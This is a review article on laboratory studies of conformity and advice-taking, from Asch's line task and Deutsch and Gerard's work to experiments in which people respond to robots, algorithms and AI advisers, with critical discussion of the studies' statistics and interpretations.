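# Conformity to Machine Judgment: Experiments with Robots, Algorithms and AI Advisers

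## How experiments measure yielding to other people's judgment

Conformity is changing one's answer or behaviour to match that of others. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the first half of the twentieth century, at first only with human groups. More recently they have replaced the group with robots, computer programs or chatbots to find out whether people also give up their own judgment when a machine disagrees with them or advises them.

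Most of the methods come from two kinds of experiment. In a conformity experiment, a person who can see the right answer hears a whole group give a wrong one. In an advice experiment, a person makes an estimate, learns what somebody else thinks, and then decides how much to change the estimate. Researchers developed both with human groups and human advisers, and those results provide the baseline needed to judge whether the influence of a robot or an algorithm is strong or weak.

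### Asch's line task

Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, ran the best-known conformity experiment. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in full. Seven to nine male college students sat in two rows in a classroom. All but one were confederates, people who pose as participants and give scripted answers. One of them had recruited the real participant by telling him that a study of visual judgment needed one more person. The confederates left the second-to-last seat empty for him so that he would hear all but one of their answers before giving his own.

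The experimenter stood two cards at the front of the room. One showed a single vertical line and the other showed three numbered lines, one of them the same length as the first. Each student called out the number of the matching line, in order of seating, and the group made 18 comparisons. On six of them, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer. On the first critical trial, they matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches, and on later trials they were wrong by as much as 1¾ inches. Asch told the confederates to speak firmly but not to argue, stare at the participant or feign surprise. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment and interviewed the participant afterwards.

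A control group of 37 students judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes, and the group's error rate was under 1 percent. The confederates therefore caused nearly all the errors that participants made in their presence.

Across 123 students at three colleges, 36.8 percent of the answers on critical trials were wrong. Individuals varied widely: 29 students (24 percent) never gave a wrong answer, 27 percent gave between eight and twelve, and six went with the group every time. Most participants yielded at least once and nearly all resisted at least once, so the figure does not mean that a third of people conform. When Asch ran 19 more students through 36 critical trials, the error rate was 37.6 percent with no clear trend, and nobody who held out for the first eight trials gave way later.

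Later papers cite two different figures for this result. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives 37 percent, rounded from the 36.8 percent in the 123-student series. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) gives 32 percent, citing Asch's first report, a 1951 chapter on an earlier and smaller set of results. In a popular article, *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) also gave 31.8 percent for a separate series in which the participant faced exactly three opponents. The right figure for the standard experiment is 36.8 percent, though 31.8 percent is arguably better for comparison with a group of three robots.

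That separate series varied the size of the group. The error rate was 3.6 percent with one opponent and 13.6 percent with two. It hardly rose beyond three opponents, and was 35.1 percent with four and 31.2 percent with fifteen.

Unanimity mattered far more than the size of the majority. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, participants made a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the dissenter always picked a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice, so part of the effect came from the break in unanimity itself. But if a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, participants yielded about as often as those who had stood alone from the start.

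Asch also had some students answer in writing, so that the group would not hear them. Fourteen students arrived "late", heard the confederates answer aloud, and wrote down their own answers. Their error rate was 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual level, and none of them followed the group on the trials where it chose the line furthest from the correct length. Most of the pressure seems to have come from having to answer aloud. But the written answers were not fully private, because thirteen of the fourteen students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. The remaining errors could reflect real doubt about the lines or worry about what he would think.

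### Reasons for yielding, and what becomes of the private view

What people announce can differ from what they believe, whether or not they yield to the majority. In Asch's interviews, some of those who yielded said they had quickly decided they must be wrong. Others had not wanted to spoil his results, or took their disagreement as a sign of a defect they had to hide. Some students came to believe the majority was right but still called out what they saw, because they thought it their duty.

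In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the New York University psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named two reasons people yield to others' judgment. They defined normative influence as influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", which means a person yields to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality".

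The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici later made a different distinction, between compliance, where people agree outwardly but privately keep their own view, and conversion, where their beliefs change. He theorized that majorities mostly produce compliance, while a consistent minority can convert people by making them look again at the matter itself.

A wine tasting can illustrate the difference between normative and informational influence, and between compliance and conversion. Five members of a panel say that a wine is corked, and the sixth, who smelled nothing wrong, says so too. The influence was normative if she agreed to avoid looking like a beginner, and informational if she reasoned that five people were more likely to be right than one. If she then drinks the rest of the bottle happily, she had only complied; if she pours it away because she now thinks it is spoiled, she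 has converted. Informational influence tends to go with conversion and normative influence with compliance, but not always, since someone who agreed in order to fit in may later persuade herself that the others were right. She gives the panel the same answer in every case, so an experimenter who wants to know which occurred has to change who is listening or ask her again in private.

Deutsch and Gerard varied whether participants answered face to face or anonymously. Each participant judged the lines twice, once with them in view and once from memory, for a total of 24 critical trials. Some sat with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw lights on a panel that they took to be the other participants' answers but that a hidden assistant controlled. The face-to-face participants made 7.08 errors on average, and those behind partitions made 5.92.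 Because this drop was modest and the anonymous participants still made far more errors than people do alone, Deutsch and Gerard concluded that much of Asch's effect was informational. A participant could reasonably treat the unanimous answer of three or eight people as evidence, even when it contradicted what he saw. However, many participants in the anonymous condition did not realise that nobody could trace their answers to them, so some normative pressure probably remained.

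Normative pressure was clearer when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, participants behind the same partitions made an average of 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as without the prize. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

Deutsch and Gerard also considered a person who judges which of two lines is longer and then gets a different result from an instrument that has always been accurate. They thought the instrument might well sway the person, but that this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". On this view, a machine can inform people but cannot give or withhold approval.

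Researchers studying robots often use the terms more loosely. Vollmer and colleagues, for instance, treat conformity as normative when the right answer is clear and as informational when it is ambiguous. This rule is convenient, but it means inferring why people yield from how hard the task is. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that this inference can be wrong, because their participants yielded on easy line judgments even with nobody in sight.

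### Later replications with human groups

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that had used Asch's task or something close to it. Conformity was higher in collectivist societies than in individualist ones, and in the American studies it had declined since the 1950s. The 44 strict replications had an average error rate of 25 percent, so Asch's 36.8 percent is on the high side for human groups.

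Franzen and Mader (2023) provide the most useful recent benchmark in *The power of social influence*. They recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and kept 202 for the analysis. Each participant sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, and on six of these the confederates gave the wrong answer. Without payment for correct answers, the error rate was 33 percent, close to Asch's. A randomly chosen half of the participants were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25 percent. The payments were small, so the result does not show how much larger ones would affect conformity.

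Earlier work on payment had given mixed results. In a 1996 experiment on eyewitness identification by Robert Baron and colleagues, a cash reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense if the influence on hard questions is mainly informational, because someone who badly wants to be right but cannot tell which answer is correct has good reason to rely on other people's judgment.

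After the line-judgment task, Franzen and Mader asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. These had no correct answers, so participants could not be paid for accuracy. The confederates were randomly assigned to give one of two opposite sets of replies. Support for giving trade unions more power was 72 percent when the confederates said yes and 29 percent when they said no. Support for giving citizens more liberties was 81 percent and 33 percent, respectively. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

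Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 percent and compare it with the 33 percent for lines. The comparison overstates conformity on the political questions. The line figure compares people in a group with people judging alone, who are almost never wrong. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the 38 percent is the difference between people whom one group pushed towards "yes" and people whom another group pushed towards "no". It combines the effects of both groups. If those effects were equally strong, each would account for about 19 percentage points.

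An older experiment, which Richard Crutchfield reported in 1955, did include people who answered alone. Among them, 19 percent agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58 percent of those who believed that the rest of their group agreed. This 39-point shift toward the group comes from only 90 people and one question. Opinions seem to shift at least as readily as judgments of length. It is unclear whether the Bern students changed their views on trade unions, because they gave their answers aloud and nobody asked them again in private.

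### Judges, advisers and the weight of advice

Most research on advice from algorithms descends from a different procedure, the judge-advisor design. The participant, in the role of judge, answers a question with a number: the population of a city, say, or the weight of a person in a photograph. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. There is usually only one adviser, the advice is usually sincere, and the judge need not say anything aloud. Yielding is a matter of degree here, and the standard measure of it is the weight of advice:

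weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a judge first estimates 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140, the judge has moved 40 of the 100 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 40/100 = 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5, and one who adopts it scores 1.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, so researchers normally drop such trials. The measure therefore misses one kind of influence, since a judge whose adviser agrees may become much more confident without changing the estimate. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the weight can be very large without reflecting great trust in the adviser. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103 give a weight of 3. Many researchers cut off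 values below 0 and above 1 for this reason.

An average weight can also mislead. If six of ten judges ignore the advice and four adopt it fully, the mean is 0.4, the same as if all ten had moved 40% of the way toward it.

Above all, the number does not show why people changed their answers. The judge may have thought the adviser competent, felt it rude to disregard help, or guessed that the experimenter expected a change. Some people revise simply because they get a second try, which a control group that answers twice without seeing any advice can account for. Salomons and colleagues used such a group in a picture-matching game. In 6 percent of cases, its members still switched to the answer the other players had chosen, even though they had not seen it.

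The design of advice experiments may also reduce influence. The judge always states a first estimate, and may stick to it partly because they have stated it. Deutsch and Gerard had some of the participants who sat behind partitions write a first judgment on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers, and errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90. When participants wrote on paper, signed it and knew they would hand it in, errors fell to 1.38.

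Experiments usually find that people give too little weight to advice from other humans. The average weight is typically around 0.3, even when the adviser is as good as the judge. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, who named this pattern egocentric discounting in 2000, explained that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but see only the adviser's number.

"Too little" has a precise sense here. Suppose that the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and that their errors are independent and centred on zero, with variance V. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the expected squared error of the final answer is

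[(1 − w)² + w²] × V

This equals V when the judge ignores the advice and reaches its minimum, 0.5V, at w = 0.5. At a weight of 0.3 it is 0.58V, so the typical judge loses some accuracy by discounting but still gets most of the benefit of a second opinion. If the adviser is clearly better than the judge, the best weight rises above 0.5 and discounting loses more accuracy. An algorithm is often the better forecaster, so a person who gives it a weight of 0.5 may still be underusing it. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when people think an algorithm produced it.

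### Computers as social actors

Both procedures can be used unchanged with machines. An experimenter can seat robots where the confederates sat, or tell the judge that the advice comes from a program. The result to expect depends on whether people treat machines socially.

The computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed in the 1990s, holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines, even when they know that machines have no feelings. Nass and his colleagues found that people who evaluated a computer on that same computer rated it more kindly than people who did so on a different one, much as they might soften criticism when speaking to someone's face. They also found that users applied gender stereotypes to computers depending on whether the voice was male or female.

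Vollmer and colleagues reason that if the hypothesis is right, people of any age should give in involuntarily to social pressure from robots, and expertise should not protect them. A participant who hears three robots name the wrong line should feel some of what Asch's students felt, and should make errors at a rate well above the 1 percent error rate of people who judge alone.

Deutsch and Gerard's remark about the measuring instrument suggests the opposite. If machines can inform but not disapprove, people should follow them when the answer is uncertain and the machine seems reliable, and ignore them when the right answer is obvious. Both accounts predict that people will yield on hard questions, so only easy questions can distinguish between them. The line task uses easy questions, which made the first robot versions of it a natural place to start.

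## Robots that give plainly wrong answers to adults

The right answer in Asch's line task is easy to see, so adults who repeat a robot's wrong answer are probably yielding to normative influence. Informational influence could also contribute, as it seems to have done among Deutsch and Gerard's participants. If adults clearly did not conform, that would be evidence against both kinds of influence.

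### The first groups of robots

In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues (2014) recreated Asch's procedure at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with four Naos, humanoid robots 58 cm tall. Participants judged lines and gave the past tense of English verbs. They yielded to human confederates but not to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart.

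The same team describes this kind of set-up more fully in a later paper, *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016). Twenty-three students sat with four actors and 19 sat with four robots. Two further groups of 18 worked alone, one on the lines and one on the verbs. Each robot wore a different outfit, sat in one of the actors' seats, and spoke with that actor's recorded voice. When the participant came in, the robots turned their heads and said hello.

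In the verb task, a screen showed five verbs. Each group member read one aloud and gave its past tense, and the participant went last. The confederates always added "-ed", which is acceptable for "dive" but not for "run". Because everyone had a different verb in each round, a participant who followed the group was copying a pattern rather than repeating a word. The researchers wanted to know whether merely hearing regular forms would make people produce more of them. If so, robots with human voices should have had the same effect as people.

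The answers of students with robots did not differ to a statistically significant degree from those of students working alone. On verbs that have only an irregular past tense, students added "-ed" 6 percent of the time when alone, 11 percent with robots and 27 percent with people. On verbs with two accepted forms, the figures were 39, 43 and 59 percent. On the easy lines, students made errors 2 percent of the time alone and 1 percent with robots.

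The procedure may have made participants less likely to conform to the robots. After three warm-up questions, the confederates chose the wrong line 30 times in a row, whereas Asch's confederates answered truthfully on a third of the trials. Beckner and colleagues noticed that conformity fell during the session and thought participants had probably grown suspicious of the group. A run of errors might damage robots' credibility more than people's, because participants can easily attribute a robot's errors to a malfunction.

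Roboticists Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita suspected that four robots were too few to exert peer pressure. In *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?* (2016), they used six Sotas, tabletop robots 28 cm tall, with a seventh as host. Each of their 20 participants did the line task in three sessions. In one, the robots answered in turn and the participant answered second to last. In another, all six robots answered in unison and then looked at the participant. In the third, the participant answered alone while the six robots did nothing.

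Participants felt more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, though the average rating was still below the middle of the scale. They also made more errors than when they answered alone, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). They did not match the robots' wrong answers significantly more often when the robots spoke in unison than when the robots took turns. Several participants described the synchronised robots as cute.

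Salomons and colleagues cite this experiment as a failure to find conformity to robots, but it can't show that. Shiomi and Hagita compared the rate of matching answers only between the two sessions with active robots, not with how often people alone happened to pick the same wrong lines. The null result therefore concerns the effect of synchrony, not whether robots produce conformity. The robots' answers were also not plainly wrong, since the lines differed by only 1 to 3 mm, compared with 19 mm on Asch's first critical trial.

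The follow-up by Shiomi and Hagita (2019), *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, used equally similar lines and assigned 54 adults to two, four or six robots. Those with six robots followed the wrong answers more often than those with two or four, which suggests that the robots' answers influenced them somewhat. But because the lines were so hard to tell apart, participants may have taken six opinions as better evidence than two, so we can conclude little about social pressure from this result.

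### Three people, three robots or nobody

Vollmer and colleagues ran a closer copy of Asch's experiment at the University of Plymouth in England. They randomly assigned 60 adults, aged 18 to 69, to do the task alone, with three human confederates, or with three Naos, with 20 in each condition. A television screen showed lines of the lengths Asch had used, but closer together, which made them slightly easier to compare. As in Asch's experiment, 12 of the 18 trials were critical, but the participant always answered last.

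The researchers tried to make the robots seem like individuals. The robots sat on boxes so that their faces were closer to the participant's level. They blinked, moved slightly, and had different voices and eye colours. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half to add pressure. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots and called them by their names, Snap, Crackle and Pop.

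The analysis measured accuracy as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On critical trials, the odds for people with human confederates were about a fifth of those for people working alone (a difference of 1.64 in natural log-odds). Each trial had two wrong lines to choose from, but 83 percent of the wrong answers were the one the confederates had given. Accuracy did not differ on the trials where the confederates told the truth, so the participants were not simply too nervous to concentrate.

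People were slightly more accurate with robots than alone (the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.26 higher). The difference was well within chance, since about half of such experiments would show one at least this large even if robots had no effect (P = .48).

### What a null result with 20 people can exclude

The adult data don't fully support the paper's title, *Children conform, adults resist*. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of robots if its statistical power was low. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a real effect.

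Vollmer and colleagues report a power of 0.78 for a medium to large effect. This means that if the three groups truly differed by that much, about 78 in 100 such experiments would find a significant difference. But this figure is for comparing all three groups at once, and the comparison that matters here is between 20 people with robots and 20 people alone. For two groups of that size, a standard calculation gives only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect.

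The reported estimate is more informative than the power. Its standard error of 0.37 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.99. At the lower end, robots would cut the odds of a right answer by more than a third. If people answering alone made errors on 5 percent of critical trials, an effect of that size would raise the error rate to about 8 percent. The effect estimated for human confederates would raise it to about 21 percent.

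The experiment therefore gives good evidence that three small robots influence adults much less than three people do, but it cannot distinguish a small influence from none. The New Zealand data are even less precise. Beckner and colleagues' estimate for the unambiguous items is compatible with odds of conforming anywhere from a third of the odds when alone to about nine times as high.

A larger study points to some influence. Elson, Merino and Derrick (2022), in *Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task*, had 119 American students do Asch's task in what looked like a video call with seven robots. The robots introduced themselves and gave their answers, and the student answered last by pressing a button. On the critical trials, 52.1 percent of the students made no errors, about twice the share in Asch's experiment. Another 22.7 percent made one error,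 and about a quarter made two or more.

Elson and colleagues conclude that the students did conform to the robots. However, no students did the task alone, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as conformity, even if the robots had chosen a different line. Some single errors may have been slips, but it is unlikely that all of them were, because nearly half of these students made a mistake and almost nobody in Asch's control group did. The study gives reason to doubt that robots have no effect on adults, but without a control group it cannot show how large the effect is.

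### Whether the robots counted as peers

Vollmer and colleagues had predicted from the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis that adults would sometimes give in to the robots. Instead, adults seemed able to resist an influence from robots that they could not resist from people. Vollmer and colleagues argue that this result limits the hypothesis but refines rather than refutes it, and they accept that adults do attribute human qualities to machines in some tasks. Even if robots had a small effect, the hypothesis would still have to explain the large gap between their influence and that of people.

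One explanation is that participants did not see these robots as relevant peers. The psychologist Vernon Allen argued in 1965 that people conform more to confederates who resemble them, because they are more likely to compare themselves with such a group. Vollmer and colleagues raise this possibility, and suggest that adults might form social bonds only with larger, adult-size robots. Their Naos were little more than knee-high and shared their names with the cartoon elves on a cereal box. The researchers did not know how participants perceived the robots or how well they thought the robots could see. The information sheet described a study of visual discrimination "in humans and robots", so a participant could take a robot's wrong answer as a sign of poor eyesight.

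Beckner and colleagues defend the hypothesis similarly. They say their result "need not challenge the claim" that robots can be social actors in some contexts, and suggest that robots might "earn" peer status by chatting with the participant first or behaving less uniformly.

This defence gives up the distinctive part of the hypothesis, that people respond to machines socially by reflex. If people must first accept a machine as a peer, their response is not a reflex. The defence leaves only the weaker claim that people can come to treat some machines socially under the right conditions. The line experiments do not contradict that claim, but they offer little support for it.

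The robots' small size alone probably does not explain the null results. Sakai, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Presence of Other Robots to Promote Acceptability of Robot Persuasion*, analysed 426 conversations in an Osaka shopping mall, where a tabletop robot took souvenir photographs and asked visitors to choose between two background pictures. In the baseline condition, the robot recommended neither picture, and 47 percent of visitors chose the right-hand one. When the robot said that a friend had chosen one of the pictures and wanted the visitor to choose the same, 66 percent did so. With ten such friends, 72 percent did. The friends were also robots, and visitors saw them only as pictures on a panel.

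Visitors also felt more strongly pushed towards one picture when the robot mentioned a friend, and more strongly still when it mentioned ten. Neither background was correct, so the friends' views gave visitors little information, and the effect looks more normative than informational. But the robot had in effect made a request, and visitors could grant it without saying anything they believed to be false, which is much easier than agreeing that a short line matches a long one.

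Salomons and colleagues think the right answer in the earlier experiments was so obvious that it outweighed any trust participants had in the robots, so they designed their own card game to have no obvious answer. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The right answer was just as obvious to the participants who sat with human confederates, yet they yielded. In the New Zealand experiment, robots also failed to sway people when the lines were ambiguous.

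### One robot among people

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that Vollmer and colleagues had tested an unlikely situation, because a person alone among several robots is rarer than a robot alone among several people. They therefore used Asch's task with one robot in a group of humans, and varied whether the robot agreed or disagreed with the majority.

When the robot gave the same wrong answers as the rest of the group, participants conformed. When it gave the right answer, they conformed less and were more accurate. A human dissenter had a similar but somewhat stronger effect. When the robot named a different wrong line from the majority, participants conformed less but were no more accurate.

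Qin and colleagues conclude that a single robot can produce normative conformity in adults. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), a study of decisions made with two robots, cites their paper as evidence that people conform to "a group of robots". This is a misreading, since the group contained only one robot, seated among people. A participant who gives a wrong answer in such a group may be conforming entirely to the humans, without the robot's presence preventing it. The finding is compatible with the null results from all-robot groups.

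The results on dissent are more informative about the robot itself. A robot can evidently have some of the effect of Asch's truthful partner, so people do not simply ignore it when they judge whether a group is unanimous. But the robot need not exert social pressure to have this effect. A participant who already sees the right answer may only want some confirmation before contradicting a room full of people, and even a measuring instrument could provide that. The robot would then be weakening the humans' normative influence by giving information.

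The robot that named another wrong line is the most curious case. Asch's task offers only three lines, so if fewer participants chose the majority's line and no more chose the right one, the others must have chosen the robot's. Some adults would then have followed a robot to a plainly wrong answer. Accuracy may instead have risen by too little for the study to detect. A human dissenter who was also wrong made Asch's participants more accurate, so the robot's dissent may have been less useful to people than a human's.

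Later work with mixed groups includes *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (Lei, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of how the speed at which human and robot members answer affects conformity. Response time could matter for the earlier experiments too. A person's hesitation suggests doubt, but the Naos in Plymouth paused for a random 0.75 to 1.5 seconds before each answer, regardless of how hard the comparison was.

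To measure how much pressure a robot adds to a mixed group, an experimenter would have to compare the group with and without the robot. Asch's results on group size suggest that the group should be small, because a robot added to three or more human confederates would seem to contribute nothing even if participants treated it exactly like a person. With only two human confederates, a third member could still add pressure, so adding a robot would show how much of a person's influence a machine can have.

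## Machines as sources of information when the answer is uncertain

Adults who could see which lines matched had little need for a robot's opinion. In other experiments, participants were unsure of the answer because the material was open to interpretation or because they lacked the time or knowledge to work it out. Machines change many people's answers on such tasks.

### Truth, trust and social solidarity

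In *A nonconformist account of the Asch experiments* (2006), Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer argued that other psychologists had misread Asch by concentrating on the minority of answers that were wrong. In *Rethinking conformity and imitation* (2014), Hodges points out that the middle 46 percent of Asch's participants typically contradicted the group nine times and agreed with it three times. He asks why they risked disapproval so often if they were afraid of it, and why they followed the group so rarely if they doubted their own eyes.

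Hodges and Geyer argue that participants were balancing three values: truth (reporting what they saw), trust (taking the others' claims seriously) and social solidarity (holding their own view and the group's together without belittling either). A participant who always dissented could seem arrogant, while agreeing now and then showed the others that he had listened. Hodges doubts that anyone planned this consciously.

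*On conformism among social psychologists*, a Cognition and Culture essay on a paper by Hodges and Geyer, recounts an anecdote from Asch that the paper uses. One student, who never yielded to the group, said "Three, sir" when he contradicted it but left out the "sir" when everyone was right. Hodges and Geyer think he was telling his peers that his duty to the experimenter forced him to disagree.

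The mixture of nine dissents and three agreements is weak evidence for this account, since someone who trusted his eyes but feared standing out might also give way on some trials and not on others. But the account also predicts that people should agree more with strangers than with friends, because friends can safely be blunt with each other. Theories based on the wish to belong predict the opposite.

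Salomons and colleagues used two of the three values, truth and trust, in their work with robots. They left out social solidarity, which they thought mattered more when a group has to reach a consensus. They defined truth as a person's confidence in their own answer and desire to be right, and trust as confidence in the abilities of the others. Students in Asch's classroom had high confidence in both their own eyes and their fellow students, while people in the robot experiments were just as sure of their eyes but had no particular reason to think the robots competent.

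A small calculation shows how the two kinds of confidence interact. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that a person thinks their own is right with probability p. They believe that the group, taken as a single source, is right with probability r, independently of their own judgment. If the group then disagrees with them, the probability that the group is right is

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

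This probability is above one half exactly when r is greater than p. Someone who is 99 percent sure about a line, and who thinks the robots are right 80 percent of the time, should give the robots' answer a probability of only 4 percent. Someone who is 60 percent sure and trusts the robots equally should give their answer 73 percent, and should switch. But if that person thinks the robots are right only half the time, the probability falls to 40 percent and they should keep their own answer. Purely informational influence therefore requires both doubt about one's own answer and some belief that the machine is accurate.

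### A card game with three robots

Salomons and colleagues tested this at Yale University with 30 people, most of them students or local residents, and three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 cm tall. Each robot had its own name, voice and clothes. Each participant played an adapted version of Dixit, a card game with whimsical drawings, with the three robots. In each of 20 rounds, a fourth robot on a shared screen gave a word, such as "irony", and the participant chose which of six cards matched it best.

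Half of the participants then saw red crosses on the screen showing how many players had chosen each card, but not who had chosen which. The control group saw only the cards. Everybody then gave a final answer, which could differ from the first. At the end of the round, the robot on the screen announced the correct card, and the players' names appeared above their final choices.

In the six critical rounds, two cards were reasonable answers, and the program made all three robots choose the one the participant had not chosen. The robots said nothing during these rounds, so they could not argue for their choice. The researchers declared the participant's first answer correct in three of these rounds and the robots' answer correct in the other three, so that the robots would not seem always right or always wrong.

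Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to them in 28.9 percent of critical rounds (26 of 90), compared with 5.6 percent (5 of 90) in the control group (p = .002). Each group had 15 people. Two thirds of those who saw the robots' choices switched at least once.

Salomons and colleagues consider their 29 percent conformity rate similar to Asch's 37 percent, but the two rates measure different behaviour. Asch's students had to say aloud something they could see was false, while these players exchanged one plausible card for another. Subtracting the switches that happened without any influence gives a fairer figure of 23 percentage points. Nobody played the game with three human confederates, so the experiment shows that robots can sway adults but not how their influence compares with that of people.

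In one critical round, the answer was not in doubt. For the word "control", every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched to the robots' answer. The robots were as unanimous as in the other five rounds, so their unanimity alone was evidently not enough to make people conform.

The researchers describe the game as having no objective answer, but the screen announced a correct card in every round, so players had good reason to treat it as a guessing task with a hidden solution. This makes it more like a factual task, which has a checkable answer, than a value task, which has none. Agreement among three robots can be evidence about which card the screen will announce, but it is less obviously evidence about which drawing a person likes.

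### Separating information from pressure

When asked why they had changed their answers, 69 percent of the participants who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or how many robots there were, and none mentioned peer pressure. Yet when asked directly about pressure, this group reported more than the control group did (2.73 against 1.6 on a five-point scale), and those who reported more pressure had switched more often (a correlation of 0.63). These self-reports may be unreliable, because a third of the control group also attributed their changed answers to the robots, although they had never seen the robots' first choices.

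In a 2021 follow-up, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of influence experimentally. Sixty-three people played a subjective game with three robots, and the conditions differed in how much participants learned about the robots' answers before giving their own final answer. Participants who received more information switched more, as expected if people treat the robots' answers as evidence.

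The conditions also differed in whether participants knew they were in the minority. Those who knew conformed more and reported more pressure, and participants who reported more pressure tended to conform more often. The researchers concluded that robots exert normative as well as informational influence.

The evidence for informational influence is convincing, but the evidence for normative influence is not. A participant who learns that three others all disagree has new information, and so has reason to reconsider even without caring what the robots think. The ratings of pressure do not settle the matter, since participants may describe growing doubt as pressure, or cite pressure afterwards to explain a switch they had already made. A better test would give everyone the same information and vary only whether the robots would see the final answer, much as Asch let some students write theirs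 down. If conformity fell when the robots could not see the answer, the drop would be due to normative influence.

Another way to separate informational from normative influence is to vary the arguments a machine uses. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) describes a 2019 experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people ranked ten artworks, discussed the ranking briefly with a non-human agent, and could then revise it. The agent's informational tactics affected the rankings, but its normative tactics did not. This suggests that a machine can have informational influence even when there is no right answer, as long as people think it may have noticed something worth considering.

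### Counting people in photographs

People can also be unsure of an answer when an exact one exists, such as the number of people in a photograph. In 2021, researchers at the University of Georgia published three online experiments on such estimates, with about 1,500 participants in all. Each participant saw ten photographs containing between 15 and 5,000 people. The easy photographs were enlarged quarters of the hard ones. In this judge-advisor design, participants made a first estimate and then received advice, which was the same whether the researchers attributed it to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

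In the first experiment, each participant received advice from only one source. On easy photographs, the weight of advice was 0.11 higher when the advice was labeled as the algorithm's, and this lead was 0.036 larger on hard photographs. In the second experiment, where each participant received both kinds of advice, the algorithm had no reliable lead on easy photographs but gained 0.038 on hard ones. The corresponding gain in the third experiment was 0.037.

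The three results agree closely, but the effect is small. If a participant first guesses 1,000 and the advice is 2,000, an extra weight of 0.036 raises the final estimate by only 36 people. Difficulty had a larger effect. In the first experiment, people gave advice between 0.08 and 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, depending on the statistical model. Uncertainty made them more willing to take advice in general, and only slightly increased their preference for the algorithm. However, the algorithm was compared with the average of 5,000 guesses, which is a much better source than one other person's opinion.

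### Belief in the machine's competence

Riva and colleagues compared an AI with a single person by showing participants both sources at once. In their first online study, 156 people, nearly all Italian, viewed eight pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots on a black screen, for seven seconds each, and estimated the number of dots without help. Then they saw the pictures again, each followed by two estimates, one supposedly from an AI and one from a person. The two sources were equally inaccurate, because one always guessed 15 percent too high and the other 15 percent too low. The researchers randomly assigned which was which.

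Participants' new estimates were closer to the AI's than to the human's. The average gap was 26 percent of the participant's own estimate for the AI and 31 percent for the human, which is conventionally a small effect (d = 0.20). Opinions favored the AI much more strongly, with 121 of the 156 participants saying it had been more accurate and only 21 choosing the human. Most of those who chose the AI explained that machines are good at this kind of analysis. They seem to have already believed this before the experiment, since nothing in the estimates supported it.

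The participants then went through the pictures a third time, with no advice. People whose AI had guessed high gave estimates 35 dots above their original ones on average, compared with 16 dots for people whose AI had guessed low. If both sources had had equally lasting effects, the high and low guesses would have cancelled out and the two groups would not have differed. The AI still influenced estimates after its advice was removed, which looks more like conversion than compliance, although participants may simply have remembered the numbers.

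The second study used drawings from Dixit. For each of eight drawings, 102 people saw two concepts, such as "serenity" and "freedom", one attributed to an AI and the other to a human, and marked on an 11-point scale which described the drawing better. The researchers randomly chose which concept to attribute to which source. This time, participants leaned slightly towards the human's concept, by about a quarter of a point from the middle of the scale (d = 0.23). They gave no answer before seeing the concepts, so the study cannot show how far either source changed their minds.

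Riva and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people think each source is good at. Participants who preferred the human's concepts wrote that an AI's answers lacked emotion. This interpretation is reasonable, but the two studies also differed in many ways besides how subjective the task was, including the time limit, the kind of answer and the measure of influence. The researchers also warned that better AI might change the result for images. They published these studies in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and the idea of an AI interpreting pictures is no longer strange.

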